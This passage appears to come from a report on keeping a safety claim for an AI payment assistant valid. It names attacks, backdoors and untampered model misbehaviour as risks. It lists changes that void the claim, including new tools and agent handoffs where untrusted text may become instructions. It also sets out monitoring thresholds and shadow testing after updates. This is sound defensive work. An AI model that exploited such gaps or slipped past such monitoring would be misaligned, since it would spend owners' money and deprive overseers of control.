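In its request for information on agents, NIST named three sources of risk: attacks, deliberate backdoors, and harmful behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with. The provider's claim addresses all three. NIST's earlier tests showed that attack success rates depend on the choice of attacks and the number of attempts, so the provider should state both in its claim. In its response to NIST, the Princeton team recommends setting reliability thresholds for each use and repeating the tests regularly.

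### When the claim stops being valid

Different changes affect different parts of the claim:

- **A new model or new instructions:** The test results and the forecast no longer apply. The payment check still works because it does not depend on the model. A change to the fallback model has the same effect.
- **A new tool:** The assistant may gain a way to spend money without passing the payment check. Even a tool that cannot make payments may give attackers a new way in or a new way to leak information.
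- **A second agent:** The provider must check that untrusted text cannot become an instruction when one agent passes work to another.
- **Different work:** If many new customers pay foreign suppliers, the old sample of tasks no longer represents the assistant's work.
- **A fault or a better attack:** A bug in the payment check cancels the guarantee at once. A new attack that works cancels the result of the adaptive tests.

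The provider should also watch for signs that the claim was wrong from the start. If the assistant averaged 100 payment errors a month, it would make more than 117 in fewer than one month in twenty, so a higher count would be a good reason to suspend automatic payments. Owners will not notice or report every error, so the provider would also need to check a random sample of payments.

After a model update, the new version could prepare payments without sending them while the old version keeps doing the work. Testing the new version on one task in thirty for a month would give the provider about 33,000 results, including some for bills that arrive only at the end of the month.
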